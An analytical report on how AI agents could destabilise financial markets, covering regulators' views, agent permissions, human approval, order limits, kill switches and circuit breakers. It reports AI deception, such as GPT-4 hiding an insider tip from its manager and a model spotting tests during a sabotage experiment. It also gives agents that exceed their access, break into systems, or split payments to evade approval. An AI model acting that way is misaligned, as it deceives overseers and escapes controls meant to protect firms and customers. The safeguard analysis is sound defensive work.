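Firms are better at writing rules for AI than at checking what it does. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks or periodic reviews. Knight similarly had an account limit but did not enforce it.

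Many firms also know little about the AI they buy. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Only 24 per cent of firms said they had a deep understanding of suppliers' systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. If a supplier's update gave a model an unintended aim, most of its customers would struggle to notice.

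The three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported. This is evidence that firms depend on the same computers, which is different from a model monoculture. Two banks that run different AI models in the same data centre would lose both in a power failure, even if they had never made the same trade.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (CCAF, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey of firms and authorities in many countries, describes an industry moving from older machine learning to generative AI and increasingly autonomous agents. The low UK figures for trading and payments may soon rise.

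### Agents that act for customers

People outside financial firms can also give an AI access to money. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes agents that could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest, or adjust investments when markets swing. Both tasks combine live data with the power to act, and the second closely resembles the automatic risk-cutting rules that caused most of the market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation.

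Some retail brokers also let customers connect an agent that can place trades. Each account is small, but many agents might respond to the same headline. If 10,000 customers' agents each sold $1,000 of one company's shares, they would sell $10 million in total. For a company whose shares trade $1 billion a day with daily volatility of 1 per cent, the square-root rule predicts that the share price would fall by 0.1 per cent. For a small company whose shares trade $10 million a day with daily volatility of 3 per cent, it predicts a fall of 3 per cent. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the sale equals a whole day's trading.

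Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed the danger to banks in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, published as *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026), he warned that agents could withdraw deposits so quickly that a bank run would take minutes, and said that large banks had already found agents attempting unauthorised operations in retail accounts. An agent that does this is not necessarily rogue, because the customer may have told it to log in without the bank's permission.

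The harm from a fast withdrawal depends on how much money the agents control. A bank with $100 billion of deposits and, like SVB, liquid assets of only 7.5 per cent of that could pay out $5 billion from cash if customers' agents controlled 5 per cent of the deposits and moved all of it at once. If they controlled 10 per cent, the bank would be $2.5 billion short and would have to borrow or sell assets within minutes. Agents would have to control about 24 per cent of the deposits to match SVB's outflow on its worst full day.

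Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia are reasons to doubt that AI agents will cause bank runs. Some of these hurdles are deliberate, since some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' automated access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

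Inertia is a good objection for now, but it would weaken if agents became popular. Someone with $10,000 could earn another $300 a year by moving it from an account that pays 1 per cent to one that pays 4 per cent, yet many people never bother. A customer who sets up an agent has to overcome that inertia only once. The agent can then move the money whenever it finds a better rate or a report that the bank is in trouble.

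Most people who would use such an agent probably have less money than deposit insurance covers, so an agent that took the insurance into account would have little reason to withdraw their money because of a rumour. Companies with large uninsured balances caused most of the damage in March 2023. An agent that managed a company's cash would therefore be much more dangerous to a bank than one that managed a household's savings.

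### How the Bank of England's view has changed

According to the journalist Les Commons, Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding and closer links between important markets, such as trading in UK government bonds, as risks to watch. Hall also said the Bank had to keep asking whether it was wrong and whether there was a risk nobody had thought of.

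The Bank took much the same position in 2026, when it replied to the parliamentary committee's report on AI. It did not think firms were using generative or agentic AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI. The Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

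By July the emphasis had moved to cyberattacks. That month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that rapid progress in frontier AI (the most capable models) had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. The models were getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, at greater scale and over several stages of an attack.

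The *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 comes closer to the rogue AI argument, saying that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics." This officially recognises step 1, at least in its weaker form, in which an AI breaks rules to finish a job. The committee links the problem to cyber and operational risk, and to many firms' dependence on the same technology and suppliers.

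According to Business Quarter, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. It warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. It also asked who should pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong. A bank would first have to establish which agent made the transaction, which customer it represented and what that customer had authorised.

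Between October 2025 and November 2026, the Bank's view of what AI can do changed much more than its view of what financial firms let it do. Hall's statement that there was no systemic risk at the time is consistent with the committee's later warning, because both rest on the observation that few agents held important powers.

The two 2026 reports also describe fragile conditions in which a small shock could spread. In July the committee reported a substantial increase in borrowing to invest in shares, including by hedge funds. In November it said hedge funds in many government bond markets were using a lot of leverage to pursue similar strategies, and that their selling had contributed to the rise in French government borrowing costs. None of this required AI, but this sort of borrowing can turn a fall in prices into a fire sale.

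Much of the danger in share prices comes from investors' heavy bets on AI companies. The July report warns that prices could fall if those companies' prospects looked worse, and that concentrated holdings and borrowing would make the fall larger. This risk does not depend on a rogue AI, though one could cause panic more easily in such a market. About 87 per cent of respondents in the Federal Reserve's stability report named AI as a main risk, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, but many of them may have been thinking of AI companies' share prices.

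### Why authorities put cyberattacks first

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 countries as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern. He warned that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). According to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*, he also worried that concentrated and intertwined investments could lead to a fall in the markets.

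Breeden gave the same ranking two months earlier. After her speech *Agents of change* (2026), she told a conference panel that her "most proximate" concerns about AI and financial stability came from a step change in agents' cyber capabilities, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that the latest AI models could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks with little human help, according to the banking trade association UK Finance. For the first time, two models passed "cyber range" tests, in which a model attacks a simulated computer network. UK Finance adds that the tests do not yet prove that such attacks would reliably succeed.

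Financial firms share the concern. In the UK survey, 57 per cent of respondents rated the present risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80 per cent expected it to be high or severe within one to three years, according to DIGIT. They also named greater cyber risk as the most significant danger that widespread AI poses to the whole financial system. These are opinions, and firms may find it easier to imagine a cyberattack, which they defend against every day, than a market in which AI agents trade with each other.

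The ranking still makes sense, mainly because a firm's caution about its own agents doesn't stop someone else's agent from breaking in, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. That caution does remove most opportunities for a rogue agent to cause harm by trading, since fewer than one in ten UK firms expect to let agents trade or make payments within a year.

A cyberattack also requires only an AI that obeys its users, because criminals and hostile governments already want to attack banks. Rogue trading, by contrast, requires an AI with an unintended aim, which is the most doubtful step in the argument, along with a large account and a lapse in supervision at the same firm.

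Market safeguards are less useful against an attack on computer systems. An exchange can pause trading in a share whose price has collapsed, and buyers may return within minutes because they can see that the company is sound. But if an attacker has altered a bank's records of who owns what, traders have no better information with which to correct the problem, and the bank may need days to work out which records are right. An attack on a supplier that many banks use could leave them all with unreliable records at once.

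Defending against cyberattacks also carries a risk. According to the Bank's July report, firms will have to fix software flaws more quickly and more often, and these changes can disrupt services. If one software update in 1,000 caused a serious failure, a bank that installed 50 updates a month would expect a failure about once every 20 months. If AI found so many flaws that the bank had to install 500 a month, it would expect one every two months, even if no attack succeeded. Hurried engineers would probably also make more mistakes per update.

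The July report also warns that an AI-enabled attack could coincide with other stresses and make them worse. This is Danielsson's double coincidence, and the borrowing described in the same report makes it more worrying.

Authorities have ranked cyberattack first for how soon it could happen, but it may not be the most damaging risk. Bailey called it the most immediate concern and Breeden the most proximate. Neither claimed that it would cause more damage than a sudden withdrawal by thousands of similar trading agents, if firms ever deployed that many. Most of the attacks authorities have in mind would be misuse by people, so the warnings are much stronger evidence that AI could damage the financial system than that a rogue AI would.

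### The Federal Reserve, the ECB and the IMF

In his Milan speech, his fourth on AI in a year, Federal Reserve governor Barr was concerned about the similarity of traders' AI models as well as about speed. According to EconoTimes, he said that traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data could respond to new information in the same way. This is the model monoculture argument, but reports of the speech mention no measurement of how similar traders' models are. His evidence on deposit runs was a little firmer, because banks have at least seen the agents.

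In May, by contrast, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had described AI as playing a critical role in cybersecurity and risk management in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026). The two views are compatible, because a bank can use AI to detect an intruder and still lose deposits when its customers' AI agents move their money elsewhere.

EconoTimes reports that ECB vice president Boris Vujčić drew attention to cyber threats, the concentration of technology providers, and shifts in AI funding. The funding shifts are a risk to people who lend to AI companies, so only the first two are relevant to what an AI might do.

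In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the IMF expected the use of AI in trading to improve risk management and make markets more liquid, but warned that it could also make them faster and more volatile under stress. It also mentioned dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and market manipulation as risks. The report came out before companies had deployed AI agents widely, so it is better evidence of how economists framed the question than of the risk in late 2026.

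None of these bodies has formally rated the four routes by which an AI could cause disorder. The table is an interpretation of the remarks described so far, and a dash means that the body did not mention that route in those remarks.

| | Harmful trading by an AI | False or leaked information | Attacks on financial systems | Similar AIs acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Plausible | – | Present | Plausible |
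| FSB chair | – | – | Present | – |
| Federal Reserve (Barr) | – | – | – | Plausible |
| ECB (Vujčić) | – | – | Plausible | – |
| IMF, 2024 | – | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

The most noticeable gap in the authorities' conclusions is false and leaked information. Such information has moved markets several times, and spreading it requires neither a trading account nor much skill, yet only the IMF's older warning about manipulation comes close to addressing this. This may be because financial regulators supervise banks and exchanges and have little power over what people or machines publish.

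The agreement among institutions about cyberattacks is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the same people speak for several of them. Bailey leads the Bank of England and chairs the FSB. He sits on the Financial Policy Committee with Breeden, Hall and the head of the FCA. They see confidential information, but their statements are closer to one well-informed opinion than to four independent ones.

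### The case that AI steadies markets

AI could make panics less likely by helping more investors recognise a false alarm. In the small order book described earlier, a sale of 600 shares lowered the price by 10 per cent once the market makers had cancelled their orders. If an AI had worked out that the company was sound and offered to buy 100 shares at $9.80, the price would have fallen by only 2 per cent. Many such buyers, each with a different method of valuing companies, would make it very hard for one seller to start a panic.

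Some of the experimental evidence supports this. Hansen and Lee's AI agents never followed the crowd unless the researchers told them how, and the models Ross and colleagues tested moved prices towards the true value when the models had accurate information. An AI can also read a company's accounts in seconds at night, when human investors who might have bought are asleep.

Markets have been fairly resilient as firms have adopted AI. In 2026, war in the Middle East caused large swings in the prices of energy and government bonds, but the Bank of England found that UK markets absorbed the heavy trading and high volatility. The Bank attributed the selling that made price moves larger to hedge funds reducing their borrowing. In November, the gap between buying and selling prices for UK government bonds was still within its historical range.

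This shows that ordinary leverage was a bigger problem than AI in that year's turmoil. It is much weaker evidence of how a market full of autonomous agents would behave, because so few firms had allowed them to trade. Both sides of the argument would predict an orderly market if nine in ten firms keep agents away from orders and payments.

Firms' caution is also a large part of the case that the risk is manageable. Banks have strong reasons not to let a system they don't understand control billions of dollars, since they would bear the first losses and pay the regulators' fines. They can also expand an agent's powers gradually, starting with small amounts and stopping if it behaves badly. But competition could weaken this caution. If one fund let an agent trade without human approval and beat its rivals for two years, the rivals' clients would start to ask why their funds still had a person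 approve each decision.

The weakest part of the optimistic case is the assumption that AI buyers would stay in the market during a severe fall. The AI that offered $9.80 for the 100 shares might cancel its order for the same reason as the market makers, which is that the seller might have information that other traders lack. Danielsson expects AI systems to calm mild shocks but to withdraw from the market together in severe ones. If that is right, several years of unusually calm markets would be poor evidence of safety and might encourage investors to borrow more.

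## Precautions for firms and AI developers

In the first three steps of the rogue AI argument, a system forms an unintended aim, gets live data and acts on it. These steps mostly take place inside an AI developer or a financial firm, so precautions there could stop the scenario before it reaches a market. Most of these precautions also prevent ordinary accidents, so they are worth having even if rogue AI never becomes a serious problem.

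### Testing and releasing a model

The developer has the first chance to catch rule-breaking, because it can test the model before any bank uses it. Tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a model completes 1,000 realistic tests without a serious violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a bank whose agents performed 10,000 tasks a day could expect 30 serious violations a day. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a violation. Clean results are also weaker evidence if the model identifies its situation as a possible test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in the sabotage experiment.

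Developers can also limit who may use a model that is good at hacking, or add filters that block risky requests, as Anthropic does on its general releases. These measures hinder criminals, but they can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to use Anthropic's models against the July break-in. That attack began in OpenAI's own testing, so no restriction on customers could have prevented it. Developers also have little control over a model once people have downloaded it.

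Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed or has a commercial reason to play down, but they depend on what the developer lets them see. Banks have even less information. A bank that read only the public version of Anthropic's risk report would probably have been more confident in the company's monitoring than METR's reviewers were.

Incident reports help other firms avoid the same failure. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that some jurisdictions require developers to tell customers about a model's abilities, limitations and prohibited uses, and that some AI suppliers may have to report incidents. The FSB also encourages financial firms to share near misses. But developers can't report incidents until they notice them, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own models.

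### Choosing a supplier's model

Firms get about half of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers, so their checks before connecting one matter a great deal. The FSB consulted on its *Sound Practices* from 10 June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices. Four cover firm-wide governance, such as the board's role and accountability for AI. The other eight apply to particular uses of AI and include risk assessment, data, testing, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers.

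The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects more from large firms and critical uses than from small firms and minor uses. The trade association GFMA (2026) had asked the FSB not to let the practices become prescriptive rules. This flexibility is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but careless firms are the least likely to follow voluntary advice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes a similar approach in the UK, offering examples of good and poor practice.

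The final version is stricter about AI agents. It calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its June suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways." This was probably a good change, because a bank can trust an employee more after ten years of honest work, but an update can change an AI's behaviour overnight, and thousands of copies may share the same fault.

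Under the June draft, a firm should investigate the supplier of any model it did not build and obtain contractual rights to information and audits. It should keep a record of the AI suppliers it depends on, and plan how to replace a critical one or do the work by hand. If a supplier reveals too little, the firm can run extra tests, supervise the model more closely or use it only for low-risk work. It may have to reject the model if none of this is enough.

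A small bank will have trouble getting a very large AI company to accept an audit. Developers' published descriptions of their models are only a partial substitute, because they may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems, as the FSB acknowledges. Plans for replacing a supplier can also fail together. If 20 banks rely on one AI company and share a backup supplier, a fault at the first company could send all 20 to the backup on the same morning.

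Testing updates before use conflicts with installing them promptly. A bank that tests each new version first has some protection against a faulty update, and if banks finish testing on different days, the fault is less likely to hit them all at once. But the FSB also urges firms to install security fixes promptly, because advanced AI leaves less time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack.

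### Limiting what an agent can see and do

The FSB recommends "least privilege", which means giving each agent only the permissions it needs for its task. It also advises firms to give each agent its own identifier, so that staff can tell which agent opened a file. Firms should limit each agent's contact with outside data, software and other agents until they are confident that it can handle that contact safely.

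Firms can separate an AI agent's access to information from its ability to act. An agent that reads client files doesn't usually need to send messages outside the firm, and an agent that places orders doesn't usually need client files. Banks already use information barriers to separate traders from staff who know about an unannounced takeover. An AI assistant that served both groups could accidentally reveal the takeover price to traders if it kept notes from one conversation and used them in another. To prevent this, the bank would need separate assistants with separate memories.

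Logs help a firm notice when an agent goes beyond its task. The FSB suggests recording the agent's reasoning at important decisions, the data and tools it uses, and the result. If an agent queries a database it doesn't need, someone should find out why. The record of its reasoning is less reliable than the record of its data and tool use, because a language model may describe one set of steps while using another. Checking a sample of the log also often misses rare events. If staff review a random 5 per cent of an agent's actions, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing a single leaked document, and even if they find it, the leak has already happened.

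Agents can get round access limits. DIGIT reports that in tests at a large life insurance company, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An attacker might also give an agent a false identity. A library of emergency scenarios for UK financial firms now includes an attacker who uses AI to create staff accounts, then steals data and makes unauthorised transactions through them. Even if each account has sensible limits, the bank also has to control who can create accounts.

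Limits can also weaken gradually without an attack. A team might give an agent an extra permission for one urgent job and forget to remove it. The FSB suggests systems that automatically grant and withdraw permissions as circumstances change. However, a mistake in such a system could give many agents too much access at once.

### An AI research assistant at a bank

Suppose a bank analyst writes reports on retail companies for investors, with an AI assistant that reads the companies' results and produces the drafts. The bank could give the assistant the following access.

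| Data or tool | What the assistant gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings, share prices and a licensed news service | Live read access | The work depends on them |
| The team's unpublished reports | Read access for retailers only | A planned downgrade could move a share price |
| Client orders | Last month's totals | Old totals reveal little about who will trade tomorrow |
| Takeover files and loan records | No access | They may contain inside information |
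| The open web | No access | Web pages can contain hidden instructions, and a web request can carry data out of the bank |
| E-mail | It can write drafts but cannot read the inbox or send | Inboxes may contain passwords |
| Publishing system | It can submit drafts | A person must release each report |
| Trading and payment systems | No access | Research does not require them |

The analyst approves every report before clients see it. A second person approves any change from "buy" to "sell", and the compliance department approves any new source of data. The assistant cannot approve its own requests or change its own permissions.

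Suppose the assistant learns of a planned downgrade and decides that the public deserves to know immediately. It can't email a journalist or post the news online. If it asks for the takeover files to find more evidence, the system blocks and logs the request. It could still put the news in a draft report, but the analyst would see it.

The assistant could do more harm with a small change that the analyst misses, such as writing that a retailer has $3 billion of debt instead of $300 million. To catch such an error, the analyst has to compare the important figures with the company's filings, which uses up some of the time the assistant saved. The restrictions also make the assistant less useful, since it can't search the web or answer clients. A rival bank with looser limits might produce reports faster, and the first bank would be tempted to loosen its own.

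### When a person should approve

People can't check everything an agent does. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), the FSB warned in its June draft that the risks from agents "can materialise at great speed" and that people may find it difficult or impossible to override agents' actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each, the firm needs more than ten full-time staff to supervise one agent, and they would probably get bored and approve almost everything.

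Firms can require human approval only for actions that are large or hard to reverse. If one in 200 of an agent's actions meets that description, a person would have 50 to check out of every 10,000, which would take just over four hours at five minutes each. The FSB suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a set value, and having a person carry out payments so that the agent has no direct access to the payment system.

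Human approval is a convincing safeguard for payments, messages to customers and changes to an agent's permissions. It works less well for trading, where each order may be small and the harm comes from the total. A person can approve the overall plan before the first order, such as selling $4 billion of futures by the end of the day, but that would not necessarily have prevented past failures. People chose the selling algorithm that contributed to the 2010 flash crash, and Citigroup's trader clicked through a final confirmation in 2022.

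An agent could also avoid approval by splitting a large transaction. If payments above $100,000 need approval, an agent could send 11 payments of $95,000 and move more than $1 million without asking anyone. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the agent's total payments.

Someone approving a trade should see which files and messages the agent opened beforehand as well as the agent's own explanation, which may omit important information. In the insider-trading experiment, GPT-4 usually left the illegal tip out of the explanation it gave its manager. The FSB also advises firms to investigate cases in which people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, since those people may have stopped reading them.

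### Limits on orders

If an agent does send a harmful order, the broker's computers can reject it before it reaches an exchange. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to markets in shares and other securities to have such checks. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers all orders, whether they come from a trader or a computer. The broker must block orders that would exceed a customer's total credit limit or the broker's own capital limit. It must also reject orders that are too large, have an unreasonable price or appear to be duplicates.

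The rule leaves the exact limits to the broker. For example, a broker might let a fund's AI agent sell up to $5 million per order and $50 million per day, at prices within 3 per cent of the last trade. It might also block any order above 10 per cent of a share's average daily volume.

| What the agent tries to sell | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| $60 million of shares in one order | Order size |
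| $4 million of shares at 20% below the last price | Price |
| The same $4 million of shares five times in a second | Duplicate orders |
| Another $4 million of shares after selling $48 million that day | Daily total |
| $4 million of a share that trades $10 million a day | Share of daily volume |
| $4 million of each of 12 large companies' shares | None |

The sales in the last row come to $48 million and would do little harm by themselves. But if 1,000 firms used the same faulty model and each made these sales, they would sell $48 billion of shares with every order inside its limits. Rule 15c3-5 controls the risk from each broker and customer, and no single broker would see the whole pattern.

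The rule's most useful protection against a rogue AI is its requirement that the broker have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. A fund's agent can't raise its own limit, however well it understands the fund's systems. The protection is weaker if the agent works for the broker, especially if it can change the software that enforces the limits. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule, but Knight Capital's case showed that a firm can wrongly believe it complies.

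*Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes how these controls fail in practice. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels or leave certain types of order out of the checks. Others raise a customer's limit for the day without making sure it returns to normal, or rely on a supplier's controls without understanding how they work. Firms may also use several separate control systems without adding up the results. The agent in the example could sell $150 million if it could trade through three systems that each allowed $50 million.

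FINRA also describes better practices, such as measuring the combined effect of a series of small orders on the price and having substitute data ready in case a price is missing. Substitute data might have helped the Citigroup trader whose software used a price of −1.

The rule doesn't apply to futures contracts, where the 2010 flash crash began. Futures come under separate rules from the CFTC.

### Trading rules and language models

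In the EU, the main law on trading is MiFID II, and RTS 6 sets out its detailed requirements for algorithmic trading. Firms must test their algorithms and limit the price, value and volume of orders. They must also limit how often an algorithm sends messages or carries out its strategy. The trader and an independent risk team must both watch for disorderly trading as it happens.

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual details of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). An agent based on a language model therefore falls under the rules if it decides the price, quantity or timing of an order. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that ESMA, the EU markets regulator, clarified in February 2026 that the rules apply even when people intervene in the process.

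An AI that only gives advice may escape some of these requirements. A draft of the rules, *RTS 6* (2015), exempted an algorithm from testing if it only made investment decisions and people executed the orders manually. If a trader copied every recommendation, an untested AI could have almost as much influence as one that placed the orders itself.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a review of firms' order limits. The review followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets, which began with an error by Citigroup. According to the law firm Linklaters, compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of how the trading systems work, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing is non-binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to take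 it seriously.

Language models are difficult to test under these rules because they may give different answers to the same question. An older algorithm that passes a test will normally pass it again, but a language model might sell a small part of a position in nine runs and all of it in the tenth. The FSB describes a firm that repeated the same queries hours or days apart to see whether a model's answers stayed similar. Tests of a trading agent would also need to include false headlines and missing data, since its behavior on ordinary days reveals little about how it would behave in a market panic.

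The existing rules cover most language-model agents that trade, but they may not be adequate. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, Breeden said that regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance and clearer accountability.

### Kill switches

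Once a harmful agent is trading, the firm's last precaution is a kill switch. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. The FSB describes a wider range of controls, from shutting a system down completely to gradually returning decisions to people. For example, a firm could first stop an agent from opening new positions, then require approval for each order, and finally disconnect it.

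Many banks may not be ready to do this. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure combines two controls, so the share without a kill switch may be lower. It also covers AI models in general rather than trading systems specifically.

A kill switch should not depend on the model it is meant to stop. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, automatic halts worked because they froze orders without waiting for a language model to respond. The switch must also revoke the agent's access to accounts and passwords, or the agent might continue through another system. Knight Capital's engineers spent most of their 45 minutes looking for the fault, so firms should decide in advance who can use the switch and how large a loss should trigger it automatically.

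Even an off switch that works immediately can't recall an e-mail or undo a completed trade. If the agent has already sold $500 million of shares that the firm did not own, someone must decide when to buy them back, possibly while prices are swinging. Stopping an agent can also make a market worse. If the agent is a market maker, cancelling its orders reduces liquidity. Several market makers with the same faulty model might switch it off within minutes of each other, leaving very few buyers.

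## Precautions for markets and governments

If a firm's own controls fail, an exchange can still stop trading. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent below its previous close, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20 per cent. The 15-minute halts can happen only once a day at each threshold, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes of trading.

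Exchanges also keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5 per cent either side for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The US adopted both rules after the flash crash of May 2010, when an older market-wide breaker did not halt trading. The Dow fell about 9 per cent, short of the first threshold, which was then 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because that halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m., according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The new price bands would have blocked the trades at one cent a share.

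A trading halt gives people time, but they still owe the same amount. After a 7 per cent fall, the earlier fund with $100 million of shares and a leverage limit of 5 would have to find $5.6 million of cash or sell $28 million of shares. It might arrange the cash during a 15-minute halt. If it can't, it will have to sell the shares when trading resumes.

### The halts of March 2020

The current market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days at the start of the Covid pandemic, each time at the 7 per cent threshold.

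| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after trading resumed on all four days, but the Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices swung less after the reopening, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending.

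Exchanges and FINRA wrote this study of their own rules, with advisers from large trading firms. The study concludes that volatility settled near its level in January 2020, before the panic. In its analysis, however, that finding applies only to exchange-traded funds, and general volatility was closer to the level of other turbulent days that spring.

Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Both studies could be right if the market was volatile for the first few minutes and then settled.

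The pandemic was also a hard test for trading halts, because investors had good reasons to sell and a 15-minute halt could not change them. If a rogue AI pushed prices down for no good reason, a halt would probably work better, as the five-second pause in futures trading seems to have done in 2010.

In the 2020 halts, CME, the exchange where index futures trade, heard about each stock market halt on a conference call and then stopped its own markets by hand, which took about a minute. Traders bought and sold roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps. That is a small number, but a fast AI could do a lot of trading in a minute if it knew that stock trading had already stopped.

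### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders who expect a circuit breaker to halt trading might sell early, while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect, and if it is strong, a circuit breaker could cause the fall it is supposed to interrupt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that traders might also do the opposite and hold back orders that could trigger the halt.

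China's experience is the best-known evidence for it. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both halts happened that day. They happened again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator withdrew the breaker that night.

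Something similar had happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5 per cent in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes. The index then dropped to 7.2 per cent below its previous close within 24 minutes of reopening, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the low, closely spaced thresholds might have added to the selling.

In both cases the thresholds were less than three percentage points apart, and reaching the second closed the market until the next day, so a trader who waited after the first halt risked having to hold their positions overnight. The current US thresholds of 7 and 13 per cent are six points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only 15 minutes.

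In 2016 an advisory committee to the SEC cited China and suggested raising the first US threshold to 10 per cent. The Working Group rejected this after March 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching the 7 per cent threshold, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching the 13 per cent threshold. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. Only the halt on 18 March was a good test of whether an approaching halt speeds up selling. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, because no fall had triggered that halt since the rule took effect.

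WFE, the trade association of the world's exchanges, studied trading moment by moment and found traders tended to hold back just before the halts. This is more direct evidence against a magnet effect, though exchanges have an interest in the answer. A theoretical model by Hui Chen and co-authors, described by MIT Sloan, is less favourable to breakers. In the model, prices were generally lower in a market with a breaker than in an identical market without one. This makes sense if investors pay less for something they might be unable to sell.

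None of this evidence involves AI agents. A system with data on the thresholds could calculate in milliseconds that it should sell at 6 per cent, and a thousand similar systems might reach the same result at the same time.

### Where no halt applies

Coordinated US halts do not apply before the market opens or in extended hours, a gap that the trading firm Optiver criticises in *Market-wide circuit breakers*. Futures have their own overnight limits. Before three of the four halts in 2020, index futures had fallen to their 5 per cent limit overnight and could not trade lower, so sellers had to wait until morning. CME has since widened that limit to 7 per cent to match the share market.

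Currencies trade around the clock, mostly between banks and other dealers rather than on an exchange, so nobody can stop the whole market. In October 2016 the pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar within minutes, early in the Asian morning, and then recovered most of the loss. A pause in sterling futures trading may have worsened the fall, because some dealers used futures prices to set their own.

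Crypto markets never close. In October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China after US share trading had ended for the week. Over the next day, crypto exchanges closed out about $19 billion of leveraged bets. Individual exchanges can suspend trading, but no rule requires them to do so together.

Countries also have no common trading halt. When New York halts trading, a trader can still sell European shares, or American companies' shares listed in Frankfurt. In 2022, Citigroup sent a mistaken basket of orders to exchanges in 13 countries, and an AI with similar access could move to whichever markets were still open. A common halt would prevent this, but it would also let a fault in one country shut markets everywhere.

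The US market-wide circuit breaker also responds only to falls. The false tariff report of April 2025 raised the S&P 500 by more than 7 per cent, and no market-wide halt could have interrupted the rise.

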